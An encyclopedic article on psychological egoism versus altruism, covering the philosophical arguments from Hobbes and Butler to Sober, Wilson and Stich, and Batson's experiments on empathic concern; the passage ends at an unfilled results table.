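# Empathy-altruism research and the psychological egoism debate

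## What egoism, altruism and empathy mean in this debate

Psychological egoism is the claim that all of a person's ultimate goals are self-interested, so that whatever people do for others, they do in the end for themselves. Psychological altruism is the claim that people sometimes want another person's welfare for its own sake. Philosophers argued over the two for centuries with hardly any experimental data. Since the late 1970s, social psychologists have studied the question experimentally. The main figures are Daniel Batson of the University of Kansas, who defends altruism, and critics such as Robert Cialdini, who have proposed self-interested motives for helping.

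The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Psychological Egoism* gives the example of Pam, who saves Jim from a burning office building. Suppose she has never met him. An egoist and a defender of altruism would agree that Pam risked her life and that Jim is alive because of it, but they would disagree about her motive. The defender of altruism thinks she may simply have wanted Jim to live. The egoist thinks she wanted that only for some benefit to herself, perhaps feeling like a hero or avoiding reproach for walking on. The egoist could be right even if Pam was unaware of this motive.

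Thomas Hobbes wrote in 1651 that the object of every voluntary act is the agent's own good, and Bernard Mandeville argued something similar in *The Fable of the Bees* (1714). Joseph Butler, David Hume and Adam Smith held that people sometimes want the good of others. Butler's case included a famous argument against hedonism, the form of egoism in which people ultimately want only pleasure and the avoidance of pain. The word "altruism" came later. Batson and Shaw (1991), in *Evidence for Altruism*, credit it to the French philosopher Auguste Comte, who in the 1850s contrasted egoism with an unselfish desire to "live for others".

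### Ultimate and instrumental goals

The dispute depends on the difference between wanting something for its own sake and wanting it as a means. John Doris, Stephen Stich and colleagues explain the difference in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Empirical Approaches to Altruism* with a cup of coffee. Someone wants an espresso. She believes that the best place to get one is the bar on Main Street, and the desire and the belief together cause a new desire, to go to Main Street. That desire joins a further belief to produce another desire, and so on down to something she can simply do, such as standing up. Every desire she has because she thinks that satisfying it will get her something else is instrumental. But they cannot all be like that, or the reasoning would run in a circle or back for ever. Some desires must be there without any such reasoning behind them. These are her ultimate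 desires, and their objects are her ultimate goals. (The espresso may not be one of them. She may want it for the pleasure of drinking it, or to stay awake.)

Pam's wish that Jim should live could be at either end of a chain like this. The egoist accepts that she has the wish and denies only that the chain begins with it.

Batson and Shaw think that behaviour can settle questions like the one about Pam, even though nobody can observe a goal directly, because people drop an instrumental goal as soon as they find another route to what they really want. In their example Suzie, who loves music, is unusually attentive one morning to her colleague Frank, who has money. Frank cannot tell whether she likes him or wants him to take her to a concert that weekend. After lunch she finds in her mail two concert tickets from her father, walks coolly past Frank and invites John. She no longer needed Frank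 to get to the concert, so her loss of interest suggests that the concert was her goal. Batson's experiments similarly give people a way to get some benefit without helping, and test whether they help anyway.

The method can only test benefits that somebody has thought of. Batson (2009), in *Empathic Concern and Altruism in Humans*, concedes that researchers can never be certain they have considered every plausible alternative, and that a conclusion in favour of altruism therefore has to stay provisional. He thinks it grows safer as the evidence becomes more varied.

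### What counts as egoism and what counts as altruism

Batson and Shaw define altruism as "a motivational state with the ultimate goal of increasing another's welfare". They define egoism the same way, but with one's own welfare as the goal. Psychological egoism is the claim that all ultimate desires are egoistic, and psychological altruism is the claim that some are altruistic. Psychological egoism is therefore harder to defend, because a single desire for another person's survival as an end in itself would refute it. Defenders of psychological altruism can accept that much helping is self-interested, as Batson and Shaw do.

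Both claims could also be false. People might ultimately want some things besides their own good, but never the good of others. The philosopher Bernard Williams imagined a madman whose ultimate desire is that a chimpanzees' tea party take place in the cathedral. He does not want to enjoy the spectacle, and might arrange for it in his will. If anyone has a desire like this, which concerns nobody's welfare, psychological egoism is false, but altruism is no better supported. Butler gave the more ordinary example of revenge, which can make a person want an enemy to suffer. People may also want great works of art to survive, or want to do their duty, or want to uphold a principle such as justice, a motive that Batson calls principlism.

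"Self-interested" is a milder word than "selfish". Someone who wants a well-earned nap that will inconvenience nobody is self-interested, but it would be odd to call her selfish. Whether a desire is self-interested also depends on who the person thinks will benefit. In another example from the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, John wants to help a man whose hair is on fire and does not realise that he is looking into a mirror. If his ultimate desire is to help the man he sees, it counts as a desire for someone else's welfare, even though the burning hair is his own. A few desires cannot be classified as either egoistic or altruistic. Stich and colleagues mention the desire to be the person who relieves a friend's suffering, and conclude that egoism and altruism are both somewhat vague.

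Because altruism is defined by its ultimate goal, even a faint wish for Jim's good is altruistic, while a wish for his gratitude is not, however strong. The definition also allows that people can mistake their own egoistic motives for altruistic ones, or the reverse. A single motive cannot be both egoistic and altruistic, but one person can have both kinds at once. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Altruism*, a driver slows down near children at play because she cares about them and because she does not want to be charged with reckless driving.

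Definitions differ on this last point. Clavien and Chapuisat (2012), in *Altruism across disciplines*, reserve "psychological altruism" for actions that result only from motives directed at the welfare of others, which would exclude the driver. On Batson and Shaw's definition, her concern for the children counts, whatever other motives she has. Their definition is more useful for interpreting the experiments, which test whether an altruistic motive exists at all, not whether it is the only one.

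Altruism in this sense doesn't require self-sacrifice. A man who is too ill to use his theatre ticket may ring the box office purely so that somebody else can have the seat, and he gives up nothing by doing so. Some psychologists do include self-sacrifice in the definition, because they think a helper who gives up a great deal cannot be acting for the reward. Batson and Shaw make two objections. First, sacrifice is an outcome of helping, not a motive for it, and someone injured while rescuing a person from a fire may simply have misjudged the danger. Second, the rewards of helping can increase with the sacrifice or risk, since someone who runs into a burning building can expect far more admiration than someone who telephones the fire brigade. A helper who ends up better off may also have acted altruistically, provided that the gain was a by-product of what she was trying to do.

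### Other senses of "altruism"

Researchers outside this debate use "altruism" in other ways, often without defining it. *The effect of conversation on altruism* cites an analysis by Pfattheicher and colleagues, who found no relevant definition in more than 74% of the articles they examined on prosocial behaviour or altruism.

For a biologist, an organism behaves altruistically when it lowers its own fitness (roughly, the number of descendants it will have) and raises the fitness of others. Most worker honeybees never reproduce and spend their lives rearing and defending the queen's offspring, so they are biological altruists whatever goes on in their minds. The philosopher Elliott Sober and the biologist David Sloan Wilson argued in 1998 that biological and psychological altruism do not imply each other. An organism with no desires can be a biological altruist, and a father who wants his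 daughter to flourish for her own sake is a psychological altruist even though he typically raises his own fitness by looking after her. Pam's motives would therefore still be an open question even if natural selection weeded out biological altruism. Some popular writers have supposed otherwise, arguing that evolution proves everyone selfish because natural selection would weed out anything else.

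Piccinini and Schulz, whose work Doris, Stich and colleagues discuss in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, would also consider where a desire came from. A child might come to want other people's happiness for its own sake because adults have rewarded her for wanting it. Her desire is now ultimate and aims at the good of others, so it meets the standard definition of altruism. Piccinini and Schulz call it "non-classical" altruism because they consider its origin somewhat egoistic. This does little to support psychological egoism, which is a claim about what people ultimately want, because the child does now ultimately want others to be happy.

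Clavien and Chapuisat add two senses of altruism that they find mainly in experimental economics and evolutionary anthropology. Behavioural altruism is conduct that benefits others at some loss to the agent, who has no foreseeable way to make up that loss. An example is giving money anonymously to strangers in a laboratory game, knowing that the gift can bring neither money nor a better reputation. Preference altruism requires that the agent prefer to improve others' welfare at some loss to herself, whether the preference comes from sympathy, a wish to enforce a social norm, or the hope of some inner reward. Both count against the economist's caricature of a person with purely self-regarding preferences. A psychological egoist can accept both, because the anonymous giver may have given in order to think better of herself.

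Ethical egoism is the view that people ought to pursue their own interest, whereas psychological egoism is a view about what actually motivates them. Someone can believe that everyone is self-interested and regret it, or believe that people are capable of altruism and think they should not act on it.

### Four states that share the name "empathy"

Batson's main hypothesis is that empathy produces altruistic motivation, but "empathy" is, if anything, more ambiguous than "altruistic". In *These Things Called Empathy*, Batson (2011) uses one example to distinguish eight psychological states called "empathy". A woman meets a friend for lunch. The friend is distracted and a bit down, and then begins to cry. The friend has just learned that she is losing her job, and she is hurt and rather scared.

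Four of the eight states matter most for the egoism debate, and the woman listening could experience all of them in one conversation. She may imagine how her friend is thinking and feeling, based on what the friend says and what she knows of her character, which is perspective-taking. She may come to feel hurt and scared because her friend does, which is emotional empathy, or feeling as the other person feels. Seeing someone so upset may also make her anxious and uneasy on her own account, which is personal distress. Finally, she may feel sorry for her friend, which is empathic concern. This is a feeling for someone in need, also called sympathy, compassion or tenderness, and it is what Batson means by "empathy" when he uses the word without a qualifier.

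Empathic concern has to match the other person's situation only loosely. It feels bad when things seem to be going badly for her and good when they seem to be going well. A listener can feel sorry for a friend who feels scared. The other person doesn't have to feel anything, since a passer-by can feel concern for an accident victim who is unconscious. Perspective-taking can also occur without concern, as when a chess player or a negotiator imagines what the opponent is thinking in order to beat him.

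Batson also distinguishes imagining how another person is affected by their situation from imagining how one would feel in their place. He accepts that the second kind of imagining can lead to concern, especially when the other's circumstances are unfamiliar, but he calls it a slippery stepping-stone. The woman at lunch might become so absorbed in thinking about losing her own job that she forgets her friend's situation.

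Some evidence from outside the helping experiments supports the distinction between distress and concern. Milner, Halsey and Fultz reported in 1995 that parents at high risk of abusing a child more often felt distress at seeing an infant cry, while parents at low risk reported more sympathy and compassion.

The primatologist Frans de Waal resists such sharp distinctions. Replying to Batson in 2009, he argued that the other's situation becomes partly one's own, so empathy is almost always directed at self and other together. Batson reads de Waal's model as having an automatic sharing of emotion at its core, with sympathy layered on top. He doubts that the core is necessary, and one of his counterexamples is the unconscious accident victim. This is a good counterexample to the claim that every episode of concern needs a shared feeling, but a creature that had never shared a feeling might still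 be unable to develop concern. Some other disagreements about empathy are smaller than they look. The psychologist Paul Bloom, for example, thinks empathy is a poor moral guide, but he means emotional empathy, and he could be right about that without Batson being wrong about concern.

### Concern that expects nothing back

Non-reciprocal concern is concern for another's welfare that does not depend on expecting something back from other people, such as payment, a later favour or a useful reputation. It can still arise from a shared past. For example, a woman may help an old neighbour because he was kind to her when she was a child. Her concern is non-reciprocal if she cares about him and is not merely settling a debt or hoping for more kindness.

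Whether people help without expecting repayment is a narrower question than whether egoism is true, because a self-interested helper might want something other than repayment. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Empirical Approaches to Altruism* retells a story from John Aubrey, the seventeenth-century biographer, about Hobbes giving alms to a beggar. Asked why, Hobbes answered that the gift relieved his own distress at the beggar's distress, as well as relieving the beggar. In-Mind's *Altruism* quotes Mandeville on a baby about to drop into a fire. He saw no merit in saving it, because to watch it fall "would have caused a pain, which self-preservation compelled us to prevent". The beggar has nothing to give and the baby will not remember, but on Hobbes's and Mandeville's account each helper gets what he wanted at the moment he helps. Proof that people help strangers who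 can never repay them would therefore refute the view that all kindness is a trade, but not Hobbes's view.

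## Arguments that every motive must be self-interested

Hobbes could explain his gift to a beggar by his own distress, but psychological egoism is a claim about all motives, and such examples cannot establish it. Egoists need a general reason to think that other motives are self-interested too. Hobbes did not offer much argument of that kind, and neither did Jeremy Bentham, the founder of utilitarianism, who wrote in the 1780s that nature had put mankind under "two sovereign masters, pain and pleasure". According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, both men mostly took the view for granted. Other philosophers, often opponents such as Butler, worked out what the arguments might be.

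The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Egoism* (2002) describes a hard case for psychological egoism, in which a soldier throws himself on a grenade to keep it from killing the people near him. He would probably have said that he wanted to save their lives, or that it was his duty, and he would have thought it ridiculous to call the act self-interested.

### Acting on one's own desires

An egoist can quickly answer the example of the soldier by pointing out that he did what he most wanted to do, as does everyone who acts on purpose. If doing what one most wants is the same as pursuing one's own interest, then everyone who acts on purpose, including the soldier, pursues his own interest.

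Most philosophers would accept that some desire of the agent's own lies behind every intentional act, but acting on a desire is not the same as pursuing self-interest. The soldier acted on his own desire, which was that other people should live. In 1726, Butler pointed out the mistake of equating the two. If a desire counts as self-love merely because it is the man's own, he wrote, then "no creature whatever can possibly act but merely from self-love", and the term no longer distinguishes one motive from another.

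The mistake is easy to miss because "satisfaction" has two senses. Satisfying a desire only means that the thing desired comes about, but a satisfied person, in the everyday sense, feels content. Bernard Williams separated wanting the satisfaction of one's desire from wanting one's own satisfaction. If the others survive, the soldier's desire is satisfied, even though he will never feel content about it.

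An egoist can define self-interest as getting whatever one wants, but egoism then becomes true by definition and gives us no information about people. The Stanford entry compares the soldier who dies on a grenade to save his comrades with another who pushes a comrade onto it to save himself. Both did what they most wanted, so on this definition both were equally self-interested. Some serious theories do equate a person's welfare with getting what she wants, but the more plausible ones count only self-regarding desires. With that restriction, the egoist still has to show that the first soldier's desire was self-regarding, which was the original question.

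### Pleasure as the real goal

People usually feel good when they get what they want, and they usually expect to. Psychological hedonists conclude that people act in order to get this feeling. The argument assumes that any effect a person expects from an act must be its purpose. But people who cross a wet lawn expect to get their shoes wet, and they rarely cross it for that reason.

Batson and Shaw distinguish weak hedonism, the claim that reaching a goal brings pleasure, from strong hedonism, the claim that pleasure is always the goal. Weak hedonism may well be true, and it is compatible with altruism. A woman who is delighted at her friend's recovery may have wanted only the recovery. Strong hedonism does conflict with altruism, but the fact that helping feels good supports only weak hedonism.

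Butler thought he could refute strong hedonism. He argued that people enjoy eating food but not swallowing stones because they have an appetite for food and none for stones. On this view, pleasure depends on already wanting something other than pleasure, so people must want other things and hedonism is false. Many philosophers accepted the argument. In 1930, C. D. Broad thought Butler had refuted the theory so thoroughly that a modern reader might wonder why he kept attacking it.

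Sober and Wilson, who named the argument "Butler's stone", found two faults in it. The first is that some pleasures need no earlier desire, since sugar tastes good even to someone who was not wanting anything sweet. The second, more serious fault is that Butler does not say which desires are ultimate. He may be right that a desire for food comes before the pleasure of eating, but the hedonist can reply that a desire for pleasure came earlier still. A woman wants pleasure, believes that eating will give her some, and therefore wants food. Her desire for food is real and comes before the enjoyment, but it is still instrumental. To rule this out, Butler would have to claim that the desire preceding the pleasure is always ultimate, which the hedonist denies, so his argument neither proves nor refutes strong hedonism.

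A thought experiment further challenges the view that people ultimately want only their own pleasure and freedom from pain. Suppose a mother must choose between two futures for her daughter. In one, the daughter thrives but the mother believes her daughter is miserable. In the other, the daughter is miserable but the mother believes she is thriving. The mother will forget the choice as soon as she makes it. If she wanted only pleasure and freedom from pain, she would choose the second future, but many parents would say they would refuse it.

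A parent can easily say that she would refuse the illusion, and nobody can run the experiment to check. The hedonist also has a better reply, based on a distinction that Stich (2006) draws in *Evolution, altruism and cognitive architecture* between two kinds of hedonistic parent. One helps her child because she believes she will feel bad later if she does not. The other already feels bad and believes that helping will stop it. The first parent ought to take the illusion, since it promises her a happy future. The second might refuse it, because the thought of abandoning her daughter hurts now and choosing the daughter's real welfare ends the hurt. But she would get a few seconds of relief followed by years of believing her daughter wretched, so she cannot be trying to minimize her pain over her whole life. Hedonists can explain her choice this way only if they think people will seek the nearest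 relief however much pain it brings them later.

### Wanting to be the one who helps

An egoist need not be a hedonist. A man might help people because he wants to be the one who helps them, perhaps out of a desire for power, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on egoism suggests. This desire involves both himself and somebody else. Sober and Wilson call such desires relational and class them as neither egoistic nor altruistic. Joshua May (2011), in *Relational Desires and Empirical Evidence against Psychological Egoism*, thinks that they belong in the debate and that one can sort them by asking whose benefit the desire requires.

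In one of May's cases, Milhouse wants to kiss Lisa for its own sake and does not care how she feels about it. He steals a kiss, which pleases him and upsets her. His desire involves Lisa, but it is egoistic because only he had to benefit for him to get what he wanted. In another case, Nate sees a car flip over and trap a young woman, Brenda, and immediately wants to help her himself, although other people nearby could do it. May counts this desire as altruistic because Nate cannot get what he wants unless Brenda is better off. In a third case, Liz wants a game of tennis that she and her friend Tracy will both enjoy, so her desire requires that both of them benefit. May is inclined to call that altruistic too, but he insists only that it is not egoistic.

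May calls someone an essential beneficiary of a desire if the desire requires in this way that they benefit. He defines an ultimate desire as egoistic if the only essential beneficiary is oneself, and altruistic if someone else is one. The benefit has to be part of what the person wants. For example, Jimmy wants to enjoy kissing Beatie, and it happens that he will enjoy it only if she does. Her enjoyment is a means to his, so she is not an essential beneficiary.

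May's test gives the right answer about Nate, but it is lenient about what counts as altruism. A man might want above all to be a rescuer, and be bitterly disappointed when another swimmer reaches a drowning child before him. There is no rescue unless the child ends up safe, so the child is an essential beneficiary of his desire. May has to count him as an altruist unless he wants to be a rescuer only as a means to something else, such as admiration. Nate, by contrast, would presumably have been glad to see a bystander get to Brenda first.

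May uses the definition mainly against an egoistic proposal that Sober and Wilson do not believe but think the experiments have failed to exclude. They suggest that empathy might make helpers sad in a way that only the victim's relief can cure, which would explain why people in Batson's experiments still helped when they expected something else to cheer them up. May argues that if such a helper wants this particular sadness to end through this person's getting help, the person in need is an essential beneficiary and the desire is not egoistic. If she simply wants to feel better, she must believe that only helping will work, which May finds implausible because people know many ways to cheer themselves up. This second argument is less convincing, because a homesick student may reasonably doubt that a comedy will cure her, and she may want to go home only to stop feeling homesick.

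### Hidden motives

A story about Abraham Lincoln shows how hard it can be to refute an egoist. Lincoln was supposedly arguing that everyone is self-interested when he broke off to save some piglets from drowning. His companion thought the rescue disproved his claim. Lincoln answered that he would have had no peace of mind all day if he had left the old sow worrying over them.

With some ingenuity, anyone can find a benefit to the person acting in any act of kindness, and psychologists agree that people often cannot report their own motives reliably. A hidden selfish motive is therefore always possible, but the egoist must show that there always is one. Unreliable introspection does not show this, since an unconscious motive could just as easily be kind. The egoist might say that the soldier was deceiving himself and really acted to avoid years of guilt. That may be true of some soldiers,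 but there is no reason to think it is true of all of them. The egoist would also have to explain the guilt, because a man who did not already care about doing right might have had none to fear.

The philosopher Joel Feinberg complained in 1965 that egoists do not say what they would count as unselfish behaviour. If no conceivable act would qualify, he argued, they must have redefined "selfish", and their theory is not empirical. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives three replies. First, an untestable claim may still be true. Second, defenders of altruism face the same difficulty, since they also make claims about motives that are hard to observe. Third, egoists can say what would refute them, which is a single ultimate desire for something other than one's own welfare.

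These replies help the egoist more when the proposed motive is specific. The claim that Lincoln wanted something for himself rules out almost no observation, whereas the claim that he wanted peace of mind predicts that he would have ridden on if he had been sure of forgetting the piglets within a mile. Batson's experiments test egoism in this way, one specific motive at a time. An egoist whose first suggestion fails may fairly make another, provided that it also predicts something. Feinberg's complaint does apply to an egoist who answers every failure by insisting that there must be some selfish motive but cannot say which.

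### Simplicity

Egoists can explain very different acts by one kind of motive. On their account, people work hard to please the boss, return lost wallets to avoid guilt, and say thank you for dinner so that nobody will think them rude. Egoists argue that their theory explains the facts as well as altruism does, and that we should prefer it because it is simpler, since it needs only one kind of ultimate motive.

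This argument depends on the claim that the two theories explain the facts equally well. Batson and Shaw reply that simplicity stops favouring egoism once there is a single clear case of altruism, because egoism would then have failed to explain something. Psychologists would then need altruistic motives in their theory anyway, so using them to explain Pam's rescue of Jim as well would not complicate it. In 1751, Hume similarly blamed "that love of simplicity" for much false reasoning in philosophy.

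Sober and Wilson doubt that egoism is even the simpler theory. A hedonistic parent has fewer kinds of ultimate desire than an altruistic one, but she needs extra beliefs to connect her own pleasure with her child's welfare, so it is not obvious which parent's psychology is simpler.

An egoist who admits a few clear cases of altruism can still defend what the philosopher Gregory Kavka called predominant egoism. On this view, people rarely act unselfishly, and they do so mostly when the sacrifice is small and the gain to others is large, or when they are helping friends, family or favourite causes. This may be a fair description of everyday life, but anyone who accepts it has given up psychological egoism and is only disputing how common altruism is.

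### Concern learned through reward

Parents teach children to share by praising them when they do and scolding them when they do not. An egoist may infer that children start with only self-interested desires, learn to care about others because caring is rewarded, and therefore keep caring as a means to those rewards.

The claim about how children start is doubtful. Felix Warneken and Michael Tomasello reported in 2007 that children as young as 14 months spontaneously help someone who seems to need it, and it is hard to believe that they have already learned that helping pays. (An egoist might reply that people are born believing it, in which case the children could still have a selfish motive.) But even if every child does learn concern through praise and punishment, it does not follow that the concern remains a means to something else. A boy whose parents bribed him to practise the piano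 may, at forty, play every evening with nobody listening. The bribes explain how he came to want to play, but he no longer plays to get them. Similarly, the soldier may have come to care about saving others only because it once brought him approval, and still fall on the grenade because he wants to save them.

The egoist has to show that learned concern for others still depends on its rewards. In 1964 the philosopher Michael Slote found some support for this in the behaviourist psychology of the time. B. F. Skinner and others held that people have a few unlearned drives, such as hunger, thirst and sex, and acquire all their other motives through reinforcement. On this theory, an acquired motive dies out if all the rewards that sustain it stop. Slote concluded only that there was some reason to think the theory might be true, and most psychologists have since abandoned behaviourism. Even good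 evidence that concern fades without reward would leave some doubt, because rewards can sustain a desire without being what the person wants. For example, a woman's affection for a friend may fade after years of neglect, even though she never valued him as a means to getting attention.

Piccinini and Schulz (2018), in *The Ways of Altruism*, base their category of "non-classical" altruism on why the mechanism behind a desire evolved. They call a desire egoistically produced if its mechanism evolved only because it increased its owner's reproductive success. "Egoistic" here describes how the mechanism evolved, not what its owner wants. Their main example is learning through reward, an ancient mechanism found even in sea slugs. They call a desire altruistically produced if its mechanism evolved at least partly because it increased the reproductive success of others. An innate desire to soothe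 a crying baby would be an example. A person with this desire wants the baby's comfort for its own sake, and so is a classical altruist.

The two kinds of altruism suit different circumstances. An innate desire to help works well when need is easy to recognise and helping is reliably worthwhile, as with one's own offspring or an injured member of the group. Wolves and vampire bats, however, live in groups whose membership changes and where some animals take shared food without contributing. An animal born with a desire to help every companion would soon be feeding those that give nothing back. It does better to learn whom to help, and what it learns stays useful as long as conditions remain stable within its lifetime. A desire's origin can therefore help predict who will receive help. Piccinini and Schulz also point out that reward can only strengthen a desire that has already occurred, so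 something else must have produced the first desire to help.

### Natural selection

The popular argument that natural selection would have eliminated every motive but self-interest confuses why a desire evolved with what it is a desire for. Thirst evolved because animals that drank left more descendants, but a thirsty person wants water. Richard Dawkins wrote in *The Selfish Gene* (1976) that "we are born selfish", though in a later edition he asked readers to ignore such sentences.

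In *Unto Others* (1998), Sober and Wilson used evolution to argue against egoism. They focused on parental care because it raises the parent's own fitness, so the argument does not depend on whether biological altruism can evolve. Natural selection must have given human parents some motive for looking after their children. Parents might want their children's welfare for its own sake. Or they might want only pleasure and freedom from pain, but feel good when their children do well and bad when they do badly. They might also have both motives. Sober and Wilson see no reason to think that the genes needed for one arrangement were scarcer than those for another, or that a hedonistic mind would use less energy. But they think that parents who directly want their children's welfare care for them more reliably.

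A hedonistic parent can fail to help her child in more ways than an altruistic one. She may see that her child needs help and feel no pain about it. Or her feelings may be too weak, since the pleasure of seeing her child do well has to outweigh the pleasures of chocolate ice cream and a massage. Stich answers both points by comparing parental care with fear. A person who sees a tiger on the path must become afraid, and must fear the tiger much more than stubbing her toe as she runs. Evolution could have given people an ultimate desire to protect themselves whenever they believed they were in danger. Instead it produced fear, which works well enough. An altruistic parent's desire for her child's welfare also has to be strong enough to outweigh her other desires. If it is weak, her child may get less care than the child of a hedonist who suffers intensely.

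Sober and Wilson also argue that two motives are safer than one, as a spacecraft is safer with a backup system. Stich replies that backups have drawbacks and often don't evolve, citing the human heart and liver as examples of organs without them.

He takes their remaining argument more seriously. A hedonistic parent looks after her child because she believes that this will make her feel better. If it doesn't, and she can learn from experience, she may decide that caring for the child is not worth it, which would put the child in great danger. An altruistic parent's care does not depend on that belief, so disappointment about her own feelings cannot undermine it.

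Stich replies that the hedonist's belief might not be an ordinary belief. Minds seem to contain information that evidence cannot easily change. For example, a person can be quite wrong about the grammar of her own language and still speak it as before, because her opinions about the rules that guide her speech do not change those rules. Stich calls such states "sub-doxastic", meaning roughly below the level of belief. Natural selection might have given parents a sub-doxastic rule that they will feel bad if they do not do what is most helpful for their child. Such a parent would look after her child as dependably as an altruist would, while ultimately wanting only to feel better.

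She would also be very hard to identify. She would choose her daughter's real welfare over a comforting illusion, because no assurance about her future feelings could change the rule. Batson's method would not identify her either, since no other way to feel better would tempt her away from helping. Stich thinks it more natural to call her desire for her daughter's welfare instrumental, because she has it only through its link with her own feelings, though one might object that a desire so well protected from evidence is as good as ultimate.

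Armin Schulz's *Altruism, Egoism, or Neither* describes this as an impasse, since an egoistic mind could evolve to behave just as an altruistic one would. His later work with Piccinini puts less weight on reliability and more on how hard it is to work out whether to help. An egoist has to estimate how likely the other is to return the favor and whether anyone will punish her for refusing. She often lacks the information, and the calculation is hard even when she has it. An animal that simply wants its offspring to be safe doesn't need to make this calculation, and unlike a creature of pure reflex, it can still think about how to help. This is a good reason to doubt that parents calculate each time whether caring for a child will benefit them. The argument has much less force against Stich's hedonistic parent, because her fixed rule spares her nearly all of the calculation.

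## What makes people feel concern for someone in need

The evolutionary arguments leave open whether a parent ultimately wants her child's welfare or her own relief. Batson approached the question by studying empathic concern, which he thinks leads to altruistic motivation. To test this, he needed to know what produces empathic concern and how to raise or lower it in a laboratory. He changed his mind about what produces it between 1991 and 2011, and later researchers have cast doubt on how well anyone had managed to raise or lower it in experiments.

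### Need, perspective and attachment

In 1991, Batson and Shaw described a sequence that begins when someone notices that another person is in need. The observer must also take that person's perspective, since people can notice need dispassionately, as an insurance assessor might when studying an accident. Batson and Shaw illustrate perspective-taking with Adam Smith's example of sympathizing with a man who has lost his only son. Smith imagines being the father, rather than losing a son of his own: "I not only change circumstances with you, but I change persons and characters".

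On this account, people feel concern for someone only if they perceive that the person is in need and take that person's perspective. The strength of the concern depends on how great the need seems and how attached they are to the person. Attachment also makes people more likely to take someone's perspective, but they may do so without being attached, because they have been through something similar or have been told to.

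Batson and Shaw modeled attachment on a parent's bond with a child. They thought attachments usually grow out of personal contact but people can extend them, as adoptive parents and pet owners do. In their view, similarity has its effect because people also extend the ties they formed with friends to strangers who resemble those friends.

Batson's later account, summarised in 2009 and set out fully in *Altruism in Humans* (2011), gives two sources of concern in everyday life. One is still the perception of need, and the other is valuing the person's welfare for its own sake. A football manager who is upset about his striker's torn ligament only because of Saturday's match does not value the striker's welfare in this way. Batson no longer lists perspective-taking as a basic condition, because people who value someone tend to imagine that person's situation without prompting.

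In *An additional antecedent of empathic concern* (2007), Batson and four colleagues reported evidence that valuing a person in need increases concern for them. In their first experiment they varied both perspective-taking and how much participants valued the person. Each raised concern independently, and people who felt more concern helped more. In the second experiment they varied only the valuing. Participants who valued the person more also did more perspective-taking, which partly explained their greater concern. Instructions to imagine someone's feelings may therefore produce in the laboratory what people otherwise do mostly because they already care about the person.

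If people must value someone's welfare for its own sake before they can feel concern, an egoist could object that Batson now assumes the altruism he set out to prove. But in his experiments Batson identifies concern by how sympathetic or tender people say they feel, not by whether they value the other person's welfare, so he still has to test whether they have an altruistic goal.

### Parental care as the origin

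Batson doubts that reciprocity, kinship or competition between groups can explain why humans evolved to feel concern for strangers. He thinks this concern is parental care extended beyond one's own children, an idea he takes from the early twentieth-century psychologist William McDougall. Human parents look after their young more flexibly and with more thought for the future than other mammals do, and people readily give the same care to pets.

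If Batson is right, concern for a stranger should depend on how much the stranger resembles a child, and little on how similar the stranger is to oneself. He and three colleagues tested this in 2005. Undergraduate women at the University of Kansas read a newspaper feature about a student volunteer helping Kayla do rehabilitation exercises for her severely fractured leg. Depending on the version, Kayla was a 20-year-old student, a 3-year-old child, a 5-year-old dog or a 4-month-old puppy. The women rated the student as most similar to themselves but felt the least concern for her. On a scale from 1 to 7, their concern averaged 4.25 for the student, 5.42 for the child, 5.22 for the dog and 4.84 for the puppy.

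These results are better evidence against the similarity explanation than for the parental care explanation. If concern were simply parental, the women should have felt more of it for a puppy than for a grown dog, but they reported slightly less. They may also have thought a child or an animal was more helpless than a student with the same injury.

De Waal liked the idea that this concern comes from parental care, but pointed out that it didn't explain why natural selection would let such care extend to unrelated adults. Batson replied that this could happen as long as there was no strong selection against it. He also cited the anthropologist Sarah Hrdy's work on how early humans helped rear one another's children, which would have extended parental care somewhat beyond the parents.

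### Measuring concern and changing it

Psychologists usually measure concern by giving people a list of adjectives and asking how strongly they feel each one. In *Distress and empathy* (1987), Batson, Fultz and Schoenrade list "sympathetic", "moved", "compassionate", "tender", "warm" and "softhearted" as signs of empathic concern. Their signs of personal distress include "alarmed", "upset", "worried" and "troubled". Researchers mix these adjectives with unrelated ones and average the ratings for concern and for distress separately. Several groups have found that ratings of concern are consistent with one another and statistically distinct from ratings of distress and sadness. But a participant who thinks the experimenter expects sympathy can circle a higher number, and an average of 5 out of 7 does not by itself prove that people feel much concern.

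Researchers most often change how much concern people feel by telling them what to focus on, a method that goes back to experiments Ezra Stotland published in 1969. His participants watched a man undergo what looked like a painful heat treatment. He asked some to imagine how the man felt and others just to watch what the man did. Later researchers mostly used recorded or written stories. In *Is Empathy the Default Response to Suffering?*, McAuliffe, Carter, Berhane and colleagues (2020) quote typical instructions from an experiment with a radio interview. Listeners given the "imagine-other" instructions were asked to concentrate on how the person interviewed felt and how events had affected his or her life. Those given the "remain-objective" instructions were told not to get caught up in imagining what the person had been through.

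In 1975, Dennis Krebs instead used similarity to evoke concern. His participants watched a man play roulette and apparently win money or receive electric shocks, and Krebs led some of them to believe that the man's personality and values were like their own. Those participants had stronger physiological reactions and later gave up more to help him. But similarity may also increase people's sense of overlap between themselves and the other person, which Cialdini thinks is the real cause of helping.

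A third method was to give people false feedback about their physiological arousal. Coke, Batson and McDavis argued in 1978 that perspective-taking leads to an emotion, which leads to helping. They found that people helped more after being told they were highly aroused. Archer, Gollwitzer and colleagues (1981) repeated the experiment and varied whether participants believed the experimenter knew their arousal level. The feedback increased helping only among people with a more empathic disposition who thought the experimenter knew. At least part of the original effect may therefore have come from a wish to meet the experimenter's expectations.

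### What the instructions do

Most experimenters compared an imagine-other group, which they called "high empathy", with a remain-objective group, which they called "low empathy". A difference between these two groups could mean that the first instruction raised concern, that the second lowered it, or both. To find out which, researchers need a third group that receives neither instruction.

In 2018, McAuliffe and three colleagues ran an internet experiment with 680 participants that included a group given no instructions. They preregistered the experiment, recording their plans before collecting the data. People without instructions reported an average concern of 5.67 out of 7. Those told to remain objective reported 5.07, about half a standard deviation lower. Those told to imagine the other person's feelings reported only 0.19 of a standard deviation more concern than the group without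 instructions, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. Even the objective group averaged above the midpoint of the scale, so staying detached may be difficult.

McAuliffe and colleagues then combined this experiment with the others they could find, published or not, which gave them 177 comparisons from 85 papers. The table shows the differences, measured in standard deviations. A positive number means the group named first reported more concern.

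| Groups compared | Comparisons | Uncorrected difference (95% confidence interval) | Range of eight corrected estimates |
|---|---|---|---|
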